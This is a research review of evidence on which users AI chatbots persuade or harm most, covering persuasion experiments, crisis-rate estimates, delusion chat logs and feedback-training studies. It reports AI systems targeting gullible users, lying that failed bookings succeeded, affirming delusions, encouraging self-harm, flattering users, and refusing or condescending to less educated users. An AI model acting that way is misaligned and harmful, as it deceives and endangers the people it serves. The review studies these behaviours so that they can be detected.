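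People with lower self-esteem made more harmful financial choices (p = 0.03). Unemployment (p = 0.08) and trust in AI (p = 0.09) were also associated with more harmful choices, but not statistically significantly. In the emotional scenarios, people with a stronger sense of reciprocity and social norms made better choices (p = 0.008).

The result for self-esteem is weak evidence. It would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for just two tests, and the researchers examined many more traits. With two domains and three agents, there were only about 39 people in each combination. People with low self-esteem might also change their minds more often whichever agent they talk to, which would not show that they are easier to manipulate.

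A much larger experiment suggests that commercial influence can affect a large share of users. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to keep from a catalogue in which the researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Of the people who used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, 22% chose one, compared with 61% of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote them.

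The chatbot therefore persuaded at least 39% of people, and possibly as many as 61%. An effect that large can't come only from a small vulnerable minority. But people were choosing a free book, and the same people may be much more careful with their savings.

### A week with a scammer

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied longer relationships in an experiment on romance scams, in which criminals befriend or court someone online for weeks before steering them into a fake investment. For a week, 22 volunteers texted with two strangers for at least 15 minutes a day each. One stranger was a person, and the other was an AI agent that pretended to be one, with typing errors and delayed replies. On the seventh day, each stranger asked the participant to install a harmless app.

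Participants trusted the AI more, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human partners. Those partners were university staff with six hours of training, though press coverage such as Prada's *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (2026) called them scammers. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have far more practice and work under threat.

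The percentages correspond to about 10 and 4 people. An exact test gives p = 0.03 if all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, and p = 0.18 if none of them did. The partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, so some people may just have preferred one app.

The finding about trust has more support. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 492 people in total. In emotional conversations, the AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when participants believed it was human.

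Twenty-two people are far too few to show who is most likely to comply. The same paper has indirect evidence from interviews with 145 people who had worked in or around scam operations. Scammers drop most contacts early and keep those who appear to have money and seem lonely, eager for connection, quick to reply and not very sceptical.

Scammers have a strong incentive to work out who is susceptible, so their choice of targets is some evidence of who is. But they look for the most profitable targets, who aren't necessarily the most susceptible. They screen out anyone without money, and they may choose lonely people simply because those people have more time to text. They also screen people because conversations take labour. If AI did nearly all of that work, scammers could pursue the people they now drop, and the typical victim might change.

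### Age, loneliness, cognitive ability and mental health

These experiments offer little evidence that older people are easier to influence. Costello and colleagues found no reliable link between age and how much people were persuaded, even though participants in their first two studies were 59 on average. Ashkinaze and colleagues found weak evidence of smaller effects on older people. The participants were adults who could complete an online study, so the results don't cover children or people with dementia.

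The most direct evidence here on loneliness is the scammers' screening, which isn't an experiment. A persuasion study could easily add a short loneliness questionnaire before the conversation. The questionnaire would be more useful in a study that lasts weeks, because a lonely person might respond to one argument about housing policy the same way other people do, but come to depend on an AI companion.

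The evidence on cognitive ability is also indirect. More educated people changed their views slightly less in the conspiracy studies, and knowledge of an issue reduced some effects. But education is a poor measure of reasoning ability, and someone can know little about satellites and still reason well. Understanding AI may not help much either. In *Personalized to Persuade*, people with higher AI literacy trusted the system's competence less, but their literacy didn't predict how much the system persuaded them (p = 0.22).

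Mental health is the hardest to assess because researchers deliberately exclude the people they most need to know about. Sabour and colleagues screened out people whose physical or mental health might make the study distressing, and Gressel and colleagues screened for severe distress. These exclusions are ethically sensible, but the only evidence left is the weak result for low self-esteem and the inconsistent results for ordinary distress in the experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues.

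### The case that persuasion works in parallel

The political scientist Alexander Coppock uses survey experiments on political issues to argue in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2023) that persuasive information moves different groups in the same direction by similar amounts. He disputes the older view that people reject information they dislike, or even become more convinced of the opposite.

Suppose support for a policy is 30 among one party's voters and 70 among another's. After both groups read the same evidence, support rises to 35 and 75. Each group has moved 5 points, though the unchanged gap between them can look like stubbornness.

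There is a good argument that this extends to AI, because AI systems seem to persuade mainly by supplying information. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the most persuasive prompt instructed models to use facts and evidence, and each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In the 2026 study, the AI's advantage over coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length. If information is what changes minds, and different groups respond to information similarly, they should also respond similarly to chatbots.

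The small effect of personalisation and the null results for politics, religiosity and race in the conspiracy studies both fit the view that persuasion moves different groups in the same direction by similar amounts. In the 2026 study, the researchers divided people by demographic, political and psychological characteristics into 49 overlapping groups, and the AI significantly outperformed humans in 45 of them. Opponents moved further than supporters, so the effects were not strictly equal, but this contradicts the idea that people harden their views when they hear the other side.

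Someone who accepts this view could reasonably argue that searching for vulnerable groups mostly turns up noise, and that developers would protect more people by reducing the average effect. Comparisons between broad groups of adults support this argument fairly strongly for a single conversation about a political issue.

Groups can have similar average effects even when the individuals within them respond very differently. Suppose system B, the imaginary system that moves 4% of people by 50 points, moves 4% of each party, age group and income group. Every group then has an average effect of 2 points, yet 96% of the people in each group don't move at all. In the first conspiracy study, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points, which shows that a moderate average can include large changes, although nobody knows whether the same people would move that far again.

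### Long conversations, deception and harmful requests

A leaflet or video is the same for everyone, but people decide how long to talk to a chatbot. One person might use it for nine minutes a month and another for two hours a day. Even if each minute had the same effect on both, the total effect could be very different. Small differences in how much people are persuaded could also grow over repeated conversations. If one person moves 2 points per conversation and another moves 3, few experiments would detect the difference after one conversation, but the gap would be 20 points after 20 conversations if the effects simply added up.

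The conspiracy studies partly cover deception. When three of the newest models argued for a theory, between 41% and 89% of their factual claims were false, and Costello and colleagues still found no reliable link with age or politics. But the forest analysis might miss a group that was easier to mislead and harder to inform, because its swing could be the same as everyone else's.

If noticing bias protects people, a chatbot with a hidden aim could have a large effect on those who don't notice and little on those who do, rather than moving everyone by a similar amount. In the book experiment, only 22% of the people who talked to the promotional chatbot noticed any bias. But the evidence that noticing protects people is weak. When Salvi and colleagues warned participants and labelled the sponsored books, 56% still chose one, and the drop from 61% wasn't significant.

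Harmful requests are where the parallel view is least reassuring, even if it's correct about beliefs. People usually act only when their inclination passes some threshold, and they start at different distances from it. Suppose inclinations follow a bell curve within each of two groups. Without the AI, 0.1% of the first group would take some dangerous step, and 10% of the second group would. An AI system then raises everyone's inclination by half a standard deviation:

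| | Would act without the AI | Would act with the AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4 points |
| Second group | 10% | 22% | 12 points |

The shift in inclination is the same in both groups, but the increase in dangerous behaviour is about 30 times as large in the second. In a study that measured only attitudes, the groups would look equally susceptible.

Persuasion can also change people's beliefs more than their actions. In their fourth study, Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they were to share it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 raised belief by more than 20 points when they argued for a theory, but the share of people who would post in its favour rose by only about 9 points, and neither increase was significant. People may be more cautious about what they do in public than about what they tell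 a researcher they believe.

Experiments on real behaviour mostly use harmless requests. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did. That shows AI can move people to act, but donors to a well-known charity don't have to overcome fear or suspicion. The people who would agree to a dangerous request could be a very different group.

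### Which predictors replicate

A predictor is more convincing if it appears in separate experiments with different models and topics. Few of the traits in these studies meet that standard:

| Predictor | Evidence for a link with more movement | Evidence against a reliable link |
|---|---|---|
| Initial disagreement | Both studies by Hackenburg and colleagues; two conditions of *The AI's Poker Face* | The third condition of *The AI's Poker Face* |
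| Little knowledge of the issue | Both experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues; the 2026 comparison with human persuaders | Some comparisons in the satellite experiment |
| Trust in AI | Costello and colleagues; a similar but non-significant result in Sabour and colleagues | No sign in *Personalized to Persuade* that trust explained persuasion |
| Infrequent use of AI | Costello and colleagues | None here |
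| Low self-esteem | Financial choices in Sabour and colleagues | None here |
| Distress | One comparison in Ashkinaze and colleagues | The opposite result in their other experiment |
| Older age | None | Costello and colleagues; *The AI's Poker Face* |
| Political views | None | Costello and colleagues |

Initial disagreement with the AI's position is the best-supported predictor of who is moved more, though this is probably partly because people who disagree have more room to move on the scale. Low knowledge of the issue has the next most support. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people were likewise much easier to sway on questions where they had little confidence in their answer.

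Both predictors describe a person's relation to an issue, so they change with the issue. Someone who opposes high-speed rail and has read little about it may know a lot about diets and already agree with the chatbot's advice on them. In the earlier model, these differences belong to the pairing of user and issue (UQ), not to the user's general susceptibility (U), so screening people once for general susceptibility would miss them.

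Trust in AI comes closest to a general trait, but it isn't fixed either. In the first conspiracy study, trust rose by about a third of a standard deviation after the model argued for a theory, and by less after it argued against one. If trust itself makes people easier to persuade, which these studies can't establish, the larger rise would add about 2 points to a person's swing in the next conversation.

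## Severe harm in a small share of users

Short experiments with paid volunteers are a poor way to find rare harm, because few participants are likely to be at risk and most experiments end minutes after the conversation. The companies that run chatbots can search the conversations of hundreds of millions of people for signs of a crisis, but they usually can't see what happens to those people afterwards.

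### How many users show signs of a crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis in a given week. One category is psychosis (losing touch with reality, for example through delusions) or mania. The company wrote detailed definitions of each sign, asked clinicians to review them, and used a detection system to flag conversations.

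By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The last column of the table shows what the October 2025 rates would mean for 900 million people:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week, out of 900 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 630,000 |
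| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.35 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.35 million |

A rate of less than one in a thousand can still mean more than half a million people. The rows overlap because one person can show several signs, so adding them would count some people more than once. The rates may also have changed, since OpenAI has replaced its models since then. OpenAI also warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved.

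These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. They count a user who mentions a suicide plan the same way whether the chatbot gives good advice or encourages the plan. Any service this large will have many users in crisis, whatever effect it has on them.

The share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania is seven times the share of messages that do. If these users send as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows a sign, or about one in 35 if they send five times as many. The two suicide figures can't be compared this way because the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

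A weekly rate also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. If the same 0.15% of users showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly figure would also be 0.15%. If a new random 0.15% of users showed them each week, the yearly figure would be 1 − 0.9985⁵², or about 7.5%. The true figure is probably in between, since some crises last months and others days.

### Conversations that may distort a user's judgement

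Anthropic's analysis, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), counts conversations instead of users. The researchers searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements with the AI's, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions.

To protect privacy, language models read the conversations instead of people. A small model first removed largely irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe".

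The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, which the model flagged in 0.076% of conversations. In some of these, Claude confirmed a user's suspicion that relatives or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. In about one conversation in 300, the user showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

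The researchers also used the model to look for signs that the harm had actually happened. They found that users had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. For example, some people sent a message Claude had drafted, then came back to say they regretted it. The researchers think the true rates are higher, because many people never return to report what happened, and most of those who adopted a distorted belief showed no regret. Classification errors could make the measured rates too high or too low.

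A rate of 0.076% in this sample is about 1,140 conversations, which could have come from 1,140 people with one each or from 114 people with ten each. The analysis treated each conversation separately, so it can't distinguish these cases.

The overall rate also depends on what people use the chatbot for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. A chatbot that behaved the same way but had fewer programmers among its users would therefore have a higher rate.

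Changes in the mix of conversations also make trends hard to interpret. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with at least moderate potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude may have become more harmful, or people may have begun to confide in it more. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that as models make fewer basic mistakes, people have fewer failures to complain about, so personal conversations make up a larger share of those they rate.

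### When false alarms outnumber real cases

All these estimates depend on automated classifiers, and even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when the condition is rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 users is in crisis. A classifier detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. For a million users, the results would be:

| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
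| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier classifies 99% of users correctly, but 92% of the people it flags aren't in crisis. A company that reported the flagged share as the rate of crisis would estimate 1.1%, 11 times the true rate. Even if the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the people who aren't in crisis, the 999 false alarms would still outnumber the 900 real cases it flagged.

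Researchers who know the error rates can correct for them:

True share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In this example, that gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), or 1 in 1,000. But a small error in the false-positive rate can change the corrected estimate a lot. If the researchers believed the rate was 1.05% instead of 1%, they would estimate about 1 in 2,300.

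OpenAI acknowledges that detecting a useful share of real cases means tolerating some false positives, but it gives no error rates for its own system. If 0.07% is simply the share of users the system flagged, its false-positive rate can't be much above 0.07%. But even a false-positive rate of 0.035% would mean that half of the flagged users were false positives.

Errors also accumulate over many messages. If a system wrongly flags one message in 100,000, someone who sends 100 messages a week has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm that week, while someone who sends 1,000 has a chance of about 1%. Heavy users would then seem to be at greater risk even if using the chatbot had no effect on them.

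In the Anthropic study, Claude Opus 4.5's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. By that measure, rating a moderate conversation as severe still counts as a success. If 1% of conversations were moderate and the model rated one in 20 of them as severe, those errors would account for 0.05% of all conversations, or about two-thirds of the 0.076% figure. The screening step led to undercounting, because it discarded just over 10% of the conversations that should have counted as moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their rates as precise.

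These errors can be large. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search messages for 28 kinds of content, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings. When human raters checked 280 randomly chosen cases, they agreed with only 19 of the model's 49 flags and flagged 6 others that it had missed. The model therefore flagged 17.5% of the cases, about twice the raters' 8.9%.

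For the most serious content, two of the researchers read every flagged message. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages the model had flagged for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 it had flagged for violent thoughts. This review removes false alarms, but it can't find messages the model missed.

### Chat logs from users with delusions

Moore and colleagues studied conversations that go badly wrong, using chat logs from 19 people that contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Some of the 19 had responded to a survey for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people with such experiences, and journalists referred a few. The researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions.

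About half of the 19 users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light. All of them treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and in all but one of the logs the chatbot claimed or implied that it was. One user began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a character. When another user showed the chatbot articles and accounts from friends that contradicted the user's beliefs, the chatbot dismissed them. One user died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot.

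The chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, flattered users or affirmed their ideas in more than 70% of messages, averaged over participants. In 37.5% of all chatbot messages, they attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of cases and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 10%. They discouraged violent thoughts in only 17% of cases. (The paper gives both 33% and 17% for how often they encouraged them.)

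Many of these percentages pool all the messages, which creates the same problem as averages in persuasion tests. One person's logs contain 31% of the messages, and two people's contain 48%. A behaviour that is common in the pooled data could be rare for most of the 19 people.

The study shows in detail what chatbots said to people with delusions, which the large usage studies can't. But it can't show how common such cases are, because the researchers selected only participants with delusions and nobody knows how many users the 19 came from. Nineteen cases would be much more alarming among 1,000 heavy users than among 100 million.

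The sample also can't show which chatbot behaviours are dangerous. If chatbots flatter everyone in 70% of messages, flattery alone doesn't explain why these people became delusional and others didn't. Researchers would need to compare these logs with those of equally heavy users who had no delusions.

Hospital cases have a similar problem. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which 61% of the "AI psychosis" cases at one large medical centre were patients in their first episode of psychosis. This would suggest that first-episode patients are more vulnerable only if they made up less than 61% of all the centre's psychosis patients who used chatbots.

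### A month of conversations with AI

Longer experiments can show whether repeated use changes people. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues ran the most detailed of these with researchers from AISI and the University of Oxford, and reported it in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to a language model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

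The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to create five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned each person to one version and to discussing either personal and emotional topics or UK politics.

At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet over the month, people with the relationship-seeking versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended and about 6 points more interest in seeking AI companionship in future. A moderately warm version produced more attachment than the warmest one.

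After the month, people who had used one kind of model had no better emotional or social health than people who had used the other. Those who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Sharma and colleagues report that another randomised trial of prolonged use, by Luettgau and colleagues, also found no lasting benefit to wellbeing.

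Kirk and colleagues also looked at individual users, which few trials do. They classified people by how their liking for the AI changed over the month and how their "wanting" changed, which they measured by sadness at parting:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23.0% of users who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signs of dependency. But if the trends in wanting and liking were unrelated noise, each of the four groups would still contain about 25% of users, so the 23.0% figure alone doesn't show that almost a quarter of users are becoming dependent.

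The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed the dependency pattern. Combined with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that about 21% of people showed the pattern even with the relationship-avoiding versions, compared with about 25% with the relationship-seeking ones. The effect was larger for people who also had emotional conversations, with one more case for every 11 people.

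The evidence for the one-in-23 figure is modest (p = 0.025 in a one-sided test for an increase). The figure is also net, so the warmer versions could have produced the pattern in more than one in 23 people and prevented it in others.

In the AISI talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) calls the overall pattern "addiction-like". Kirk and colleagues are more cautious, because larger doses of an addictive drug usually produce more dependence, whereas the warmest model put people off. They think users are more likely to lose time for healthier activities, though they accept that vulnerable users could suffer direct harm.

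The trial was too small to detect a rare crisis. At OpenAI's rate, only one or two of its 2,028 participants would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Around 220 people dropped out before the end, and anyone who had a crisis could easily have been among them.

### What the data can establish about cause

People in crisis may turn to chatbots, chatbots may make a crisis worse, or both may be true. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 adults is in crisis in a given week and that people in crisis are twice as likely to use a chatbot. About 2 in 1,000 users would then be in crisis, even if chatbots harmed nobody. Chatbots could also help some people and harm others, leaving the overall rate of crisis unchanged.

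The Anthropic data fit all of these explanations. Conversations with more vulnerable users more often had the potential to distort beliefs or decisions, but this may be because vulnerable people bring riskier topics. In the conversations that could distort beliefs, users typically asked for confirmation, received it, and then made larger claims. Both the user and the chatbot seem to contribute to this process. The data don't show what the same people would have believed if they had talked to a more sceptical chatbot or to nobody.

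The order of events in a chat log is suggestive but has the same limitation. Moore and colleagues found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely both to express romantic interest and to continue. The logs often cover only part of a person's chatbot use and rarely include a medical history, so researchers can't tell from them whether an illness had already begun.

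Moore told Futurism that chatbots "encourage, or at least play a role in," delusional spirals (Dupré, 2026, *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*). The logs support this fairly well, since they contain many messages in which a chatbot endorsed a delusion, but they don't establish that any of the 19 people would have stayed well without the chatbot.

Random assignment can answer the question for attachment, as Kirk and colleagues showed. It would be unethical to assign people to a chatbot that researchers expected to worsen psychosis, but a developer could learn something similar by releasing a safer version to users in random order. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%, but this measures the chatbot's behavior. Comparing users who received an update early with those who received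 it later could show whether fewer of the early users developed signs of a crisis.

If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week and a safer model reduced that share by a tenth, such a comparison would need about 2 million users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No academic trial could recruit that many, but it's a small fraction of ChatGPT's users. The researchers would also need evidence from outside the chats, such as follow-up surveys or medical records that users agreed to share, because a safer chatbot might change what people disclose without changing their mental health.

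## AI systems that treat vulnerable users differently

A chatbot may harm a small share of its users because they are easier to influence. It may also behave worse towards those users than towards others, even if nobody designed it to.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how AI systems could come to treat vulnerable users differently. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a high score. The score represented user feedback, such as a thumbs-up. Companies have reason to train on such feedback because it is free and reflects how satisfied users are.

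### Training a chatbot on users' approval

All the users in the experiment were simulated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, and another language model played the user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. In each round of training, the top-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The chatbot was usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely.

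There were four environments:

- In therapy conversations, the user wants to give in to a habit such as gambling or drinking, and rates the chatbot highly if it encourages them.
- In booking conversations, the user asks for a ticket or reservation, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users give low ratings when the chatbot mentions the error.
- In advice conversations, the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who try it have a good experience and may rate later replies more highly.
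- In political conversations, the user's question reveals their opinion, and they reward agreement.

When every user rewarded harmful behaviour, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds. It told users that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the drawbacks of risky choices and agreed with extreme political views. In one therapy conversation, it praised a pharmacist's plan to take medication from work and sell it for gambling money.

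Many real people would rather hear a hard truth from a therapist, so Williams and colleagues then split the therapy users into "gameable" users, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and others who didn't. The chatbot saw a profile of each user, presented as its memory of earlier conversations. Gameable users' profiles implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others' profiles described them as independent.

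Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while responding appropriately to everyone else.

### Why the reward favours targeting

Some made-up ratings show why training leads to this behaviour:

| | Chatbot encourages the habit | Chatbot discourages the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Gameable user | 9 | 4 |
| Other user | 2 | 8 |

If 2% of users are gameable, a chatbot that encourages everyone gets an average rating of 2.14, and one that discourages everyone gets 7.92. A chatbot that encourages only the gameable users and discourages the rest gets the highest possible average, 8.02, because the gameable users rate it 9 and the others rate it 8.

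The best-rated reply to a gameable user is the same whether such users are 2% of the population or half of it. Their share affects only how often they appear in training and how much the average rises, which is just 0.1 points here. This may be why Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the effect weakened as the share shrank.

The calculation assumes that the chatbot can tell the two types of user apart. If it knows only that a user is gameable with probability p, encouragement earns a higher expected rating only when 9p + 2(1 − p) is greater than 4p + 8(1 − p), which requires p to be above 6/11, or about 55%. To raise the probability from 2% to 55%, a cue would have to be about 59 times as common among gameable users as among others. Few real signs of vulnerability are likely to be that informative. The cues in the experiment were that informative because the researchers had Claude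 write them into the profiles.

In follow-up experiments, half the users were gameable and different cues identified them. One set of profiles differed only in hints about the user's favourite colour, such as a lucky red armband or a blue stress ball. The chatbot learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than when the profiles implied gullibility. The word "gullible" may have made the original model more careful.

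In another experiment, both types of user began with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only from how the conversation developed. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. If those rates held when only 2% of users were gameable, 93% of the harmful conversations would be with users who disliked the harmful behaviour, and their ratings would push the chatbot towards caution. The follow-ups show that a chatbot can target users by a cue unrelated to vulnerability, but they don't show that a weak cue is enough to target a small minority.

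### Tests and safeguards that missed the problem

After training with 2% gameable users, the model scored the same as the original model on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). This could be because the harmful behaviour appears only with certain profiles and the tests don't include them. But scores often didn't change even when every user in training was gameable, so the tests also seem poor at detecting this kind of harm.

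Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in therapy conversations fell only a little, although benchmark scores improved. A company that relied on those scores would have thought the model had become safer.

The other safeguard used a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in booking conversations it led the chatbot to stop lying about failed bookings and start talking users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

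### From simulated to real feedback

These experiments show that this kind of training can produce harmful behaviour, but they don't measure how often that happens in real products. The researchers chose the 2% figure, and nobody knows what share of real users would reward harmful advice. The conversations had only one or two turns. The researchers found similar harmful behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these are also small by current standards.

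Training on real feedback has produced milder versions of the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to earn "love" reactions. Users tended to give these at the end of a conversation, so the chatbot learned to end conversations. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and sometimes it said goodbye in every turn.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that models trained to predict users' thumbs-up were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. People often clicked thumbs-up during closing pleasantries, which rewarded flattery. The balance of positive and negative feedback also differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict ratings by recognising the type of conversation instead of judging the reply. The team used the predictions only as an extra score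 for ranking candidate replies.

Both cases confirm that real feedback rewards behavior nobody intended, although neither involved singling out vulnerable users. The second also shows that a model can recognize which conversations get better ratings, and targeting requires a similar ability.

Feedback from paid raters or other AI systems makes it harder for a model to target individuals, because the model usually has no information about who will rate it. Such feedback can still reward bad behaviour towards everyone. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that when AI-written grading criteria equate supportiveness with validation and deference, training can make a model more sycophantic.

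### Worse answers for some users

Models can also treat people unequally without being trained on user feedback. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 multiple-choice questions preceded by short user biographies. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate when the biography described a user with less education or a non-native English speaker than when there was no biography.

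Claude refused nearly 11% of questions when a biography described the user as a less educated non-native speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. When it refused less educated users, its language was condescending or mocking 44% of the time. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no rise in refusals. All three models are now old, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their AI-written biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results.

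A later study suggests that newer models have fixed part of the problem. Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, added descriptions of the user to factual questions and told the models to answer objectively. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from two versions of Claude:

| Questions | Model | No description | Sceptical user | Credulous user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | Claude 3 Sonnet | 87.6 | 78.3 | 49.4 |
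| General trivia | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.8 | 91.2 | 92.3 |
| Obscure facts | Claude 3 Sonnet | 12.2 | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| Obscure facts | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.5 | 16.0 | 14.5 |

On trivia, the older model often lectured credulous users instead of answering, while the newer one treated everyone about equally. On obscure facts, the newer model still lost about half its accuracy when given a description of the user, whether that user was credulous or sceptical. This looks more like a general weakness with irrelevant information than a bias against credulous people. In many failures, the models claimed not to know something they had answered correctly without a description of the user. For example, one model declined to name the river that flows through a gorge because the user was an orthodontist.

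Most people don't tell a model who they are, but their writing gives clues. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that signs of race, gender and age in a user's writing changed models' answers on medicine, law, politics, government benefits and salaries. For example, the models recommended lower salaries for non-White job applicants.

*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested how fluency affects the quality of replies by translating real Chinese requests into English at different levels of skill and giving them to 34 models. Each one-point improvement in an aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, raised the quality of the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of 5. Going from the worst to the best score on an aspect such as organisation or vocabulary would add at most about 0.4 points. The effect is modest, and part of it may arise because less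 fluent requests are less clear about what the user wants.

A user's emotional state may matter too. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to sound warmer. The warm models made 6.8 percentage points more errors than the originals on plain questions, and 11.9 points more when the user expressed sadness. Their scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics mostly didn't change.

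Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth makes models less reliable. They trained models on similar conversations without changing the tone, and reliability fell at least as much as it did with warm conversations. On one test of truthfulness, Llama's accuracy dropped from 74% to 65% whether it was trained on the warm or the unaltered conversations. But when Ibrahim and colleagues trained two models on their own set of conversations rewritten in a cold style, reliability stayed steady or improved. The results may conflict because Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, which could do more damage whatever the tone.

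Their objection is stronger for the overall drop in reliability than for the extra errors with sad users, because general damage from training would explain the extra errors only if the damage were worse when users were sad.

### Comparing replies in matched pairs

These studies share a method that could also detect targeted manipulation. Researchers keep the request the same, change only the information the model is given about the user, and compare the two replies.

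Suppose an evaluation uses 50 user profiles and sends 100 requests with each, for a total of 5,000 replies. System C manipulates 1% of the time whatever the profile. System D manipulates 50% of the time with one profile, say a recently bereaved user, and never with the other 49:

| | Manipulative replies to the bereaved user | Manipulative replies to the other 49 | Pooled propensity |
|---|---|---|---|
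| System C | 1 of 100 | 49 of 4,900 | 1% |
| System D | 50 of 100 | 0 of 4,900 | 1% |

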